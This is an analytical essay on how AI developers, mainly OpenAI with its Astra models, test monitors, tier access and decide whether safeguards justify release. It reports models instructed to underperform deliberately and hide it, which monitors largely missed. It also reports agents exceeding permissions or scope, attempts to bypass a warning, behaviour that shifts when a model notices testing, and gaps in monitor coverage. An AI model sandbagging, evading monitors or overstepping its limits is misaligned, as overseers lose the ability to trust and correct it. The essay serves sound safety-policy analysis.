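OpenAI used another good design to test auto-review, a separate model that approves or rejects an agent's riskier commands. OpenAI measured recall on 30 synthetic forbidden actions in each of six categories, and replayed 5,000 requests from employees' agents to see how often auto-review would interrupt ordinary work. With only 30 cases per category, recall in a category could be as low as 89% even if auto-review rejected all of them.

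A monitor's recall can also fall when the model it watches changes. OpenAI told Astra and Sol to deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide it. A monitor that read only the models' reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's. The first layer of OpenAI's production monitor, which also reads a model's actions, caught almost none of either model's errors. Monitors with the full record caught every case in which Astra attacked a planted decoy, probably because the actions were so incriminating. Because Astra was following instructions, these tests don't show that it would underperform without being told to. But OpenAI concedes that it probably couldn't reliably catch covert underperformance, and a model that underperforms in a capability test could get weaker safeguards than it needs.

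A monitor may also not cover all traffic, or may be unable to stop what it flags. OpenAI doesn't run its misalignment monitor on Astra in one of its older developer interfaces, where the model can't reason and use tools at the same time. Certain requests through a newer interface can trigger an alert, but OpenAI can't link them into one conversation or stop it automatically. In an estimate of remaining harm, such alerts count as misses unless somebody acts on them in time.

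### Graded access as a set of tiers

A developer can also release a model to everyone but reserve its most dangerous abilities for some users. OpenAI in effect has four tiers of users for Astra's cybersecurity abilities.

| Users | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk | Astra refuses most work that could serve either attack or defence |
| Ordinary users | Full safeguards |
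| Verified defenders in the Daybreak Blue programme | Fewer refusals for authorised defensive work |
| A small group of testers | First access to advanced cybersecurity work |

Vetting helps because the same request can carry a different risk depending on who sends it. Suppose attackers send 2% of the exploit requests that come from ordinary users, but only 0.02% of those that come from verified defenders. A developer that refuses requests with more than a 0.5% chance of coming from an attacker should refuse the ordinary users and help the defenders. A classifier that reads only the text couldn't make that distinction if the requests were identical.

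Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that asked for a working demonstration of an exploit under ordinary access, compared with 92% under Daybreak Blue. The programme still has limits, since Astra fully completed only 3.5% of the requests in a broader test of advanced cyber work.

These tests measure how useful Astra is to defenders. They don't measure how well OpenAI keeps attackers out of the programme, and much of the remaining harm now depends on that. If attackers' requests succeeded at the same rates as those in the test, one attacker inside the programme would get as many exploits as 38 outside it, so admitting one attacker in 38 would roughly double the number of exploits that attackers obtain. OpenAI requires individual members to use stronger account security and keeps monitoring them, partly because somebody could take over a trusted account.

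Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to vetted partners, with probes to monitor for misuse, according to *Section 3*, hugobowne's summary of part of the model's system card.

Starting with a small group also gives a developer time to find faults before wider release. But a month with few problems among a few hundred vetted testers is weak evidence of how much the public would misuse the model, because the testers probably include no attackers. It is better evidence about false alarms and harm the model does unprompted.

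### What decided the Astra and GPT-6.1 cases

OpenAI used numerical thresholds to set Astra's risk level in biology. Astra scored above the cut point on three of four tests for the "High" level and on none of four for "Critical". On one virology test, for example, Astra scored 56%, while the cut point was 31%, about what an expert at the 80th percentile scores.

The cybersecurity evidence on Astra was mixed. OpenAI's experts watched Astra find unknown flaws in a widely used browser and break into it within 29 hours. That version lacked some protections, but Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. Irregular, an outside testing company, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the success rate on the easy challenges in one set rose from 14% for Sol to 63% for Astra. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven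 hardest challenges. OpenAI still judged that Astra was at the Critical level. It had begun to strengthen its controls in August, when it could not yet rule that level out.

The risk level determines how strong the safeguards must be. OpenAI decided separately whether Astra's safeguards were strong enough. Its Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and the company's leaders found the safeguards sufficient, using an internal report that OpenAI keeps partly secret because it could help attackers. The public summary includes no minimum recall and no limit on remaining harm, so an outsider can't tell what result would have stopped the release.

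By contrast, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to Reuters (September 2026) in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. These tests concerned the model's own behaviour rather than a classifier's accuracy, and "reliably" is not a threshold without a stated limit on how often the model may exceed its scope.

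Astra didn't always stay within its limits either. In one low-stakes test, it tried to get around a warning in 17.4% of runs. On 29 September, OpenAI launched dots, always-on agents that run on Astra. In a test where permissions changed over a series of tasks, a dot moderately overstepped them in 8.6% of runs with five tasks between the first and last, and in 19.7% of runs with ten. OpenAI saw no severe breach in that test. The company evidently accepts some overstepping, so to judge the GPT-6.1 decision, readers would need that model's rates on the same tests, the severity of its violations and the limit OpenAI applied.

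### Safety cases and the EU Code

A developer can make such reasoning explicit in a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety cases come from safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes them as one way for developers to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, meaning that they pose no unacceptable risk.

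For the coding agent, the main claim might be that no more than 200 harmful actions a month will run. It would need supporting claims about the number of attempts, the classifier's misses and the reviewers' catch rate, each with its own evidence. The best estimate of 148 is below the limit, but the true figure could be around 600, because the audit of 10,000 allowed actions is compatible with up to 555 harmful ones in the low tier and reviewers miss about 50 more. The operator would have to audit more actions, restrict the agent or defend a higher limit.

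The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires a similar argument from developers that sign it. The code is a voluntary way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, and its safety chapter covers the most capable models. For each large-scale risk, the developer has to define measurable risk tiers that describe the whole model rather than single cases. The tiers are based on the model's capabilities, and at least one has to be a tier the model hasn't reached.

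The Code also requires the developer to justify how it decides whether a risk is acceptable. The developer has to leave a safety margin, because tests may miss abilities and attackers may defeat safeguards. It may go ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable. Otherwise it has to reduce the risk first, for example by adding safeguards, restricting access or keeping the model off the market. The Code lets each developer set the numbers, so two companies could accept very different amounts of remaining harm and both comply.

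In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices fit the Code and a California law (OpenAI, 2026). The framework applies to models that the company has released and, in some cases, to internal use where a model might get around oversight, which OpenAI treats as a separate risk.

### Too few releases to check the forecast

If a developer combined all this evidence into a probability that a release would lead to a catastrophe, there would be too few releases to check whether that probability was calibrated. After ten releases without a catastrophe, the true risk per release could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the risk was at most 5% would take 59 releases without a catastrophe, or almost ten years at six releases a year. These figures assume that the releases are alike, but each new model is usually more capable than the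 last.

Developers can instead check forecasts of more common events. For example, OpenAI can compare the serious flags in its simulation with what its monitors find in real internal coding work. A run of accurate forecasts would make the next one more credible. But a model may behave better in the simulation if it notices it is being tested. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 8.8% of simulated tasks, compared with 0.75% in the original traffic, which came from several models. Even accurate forecasts of common misbehaviour wouldn't show that a developer can predict a catastrophe.

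### Fixed thresholds or judgement

*OpenAI Preparedness Framework* favours making deployment depend on test results "in a prespecified way". A developer that has spent heavily on a model has strong reasons to judge its safeguards sufficient, and a threshold set beforehand makes it harder to do so quietly and lets outsiders check the decision. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that the policies it compared set conditions for halting deployment if safeguards are inadequate. Such a condition is hard to enforce if nobody has defined "inadequate". *GPT-6 Astra*, a critical commentary on the system card, makes a similar complaint about OpenAI's tests of whether Astra could speed up AI research. All the scores rose, but its author couldn't tell what score would have required a response.

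In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, thezvi argues that developers should set fixed thresholds below the point where a model becomes dangerous, because no team of testers can draw out everything that internet users will eventually get from it.

The case for judgement is that test scores are often poor measures of danger. On one of Astra's biology tests, it scored 63% if refusals counted as wrong answers and 90% if they counted as right ones, so whether it reached the 80% cut point depended on how refusals were scored. It scored 100% on a test of exploiting known browser flaws, and OpenAI suspects this was partly because it had seen such flaws in training. In another test, the name of a variable gave away how many answers were correct. A developer that followed its thresholds mechanically could restrict a harmless model or release a dangerous one, and its thresholds would not cover dangers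 that nobody foresaw.

Companies use thresholds mainly to start a review. According to *All the Lab's AI Safety Plans* (2025), Google DeepMind has governance bodies review and approve a response plan once a model reaches an alert threshold, and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reports to the company's leaders and a board committee. Such reviews help ensure that somebody considers the evidence, but leave the reviewers free to accept almost any result.

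A developer could combine the two approaches by publishing the thresholds that would block a release, such as an upper limit on remaining harm or a minimum recall at a stated false positive rate, and letting its reviewers add restrictions for any reason. To release a model that failed, the reviewers would have to publish the result and their reasons, and get approval from someone outside the company. Reviewers could then use their judgement to catch a danger that the tests missed, as arguably happened with GPT-6.1, but the developer couldn't excuse a bad result in private. For the rarest harms, where nobody can estimate the number of attempts or the damage from each, even the published limit on remaining harm would depend largely on judgement.
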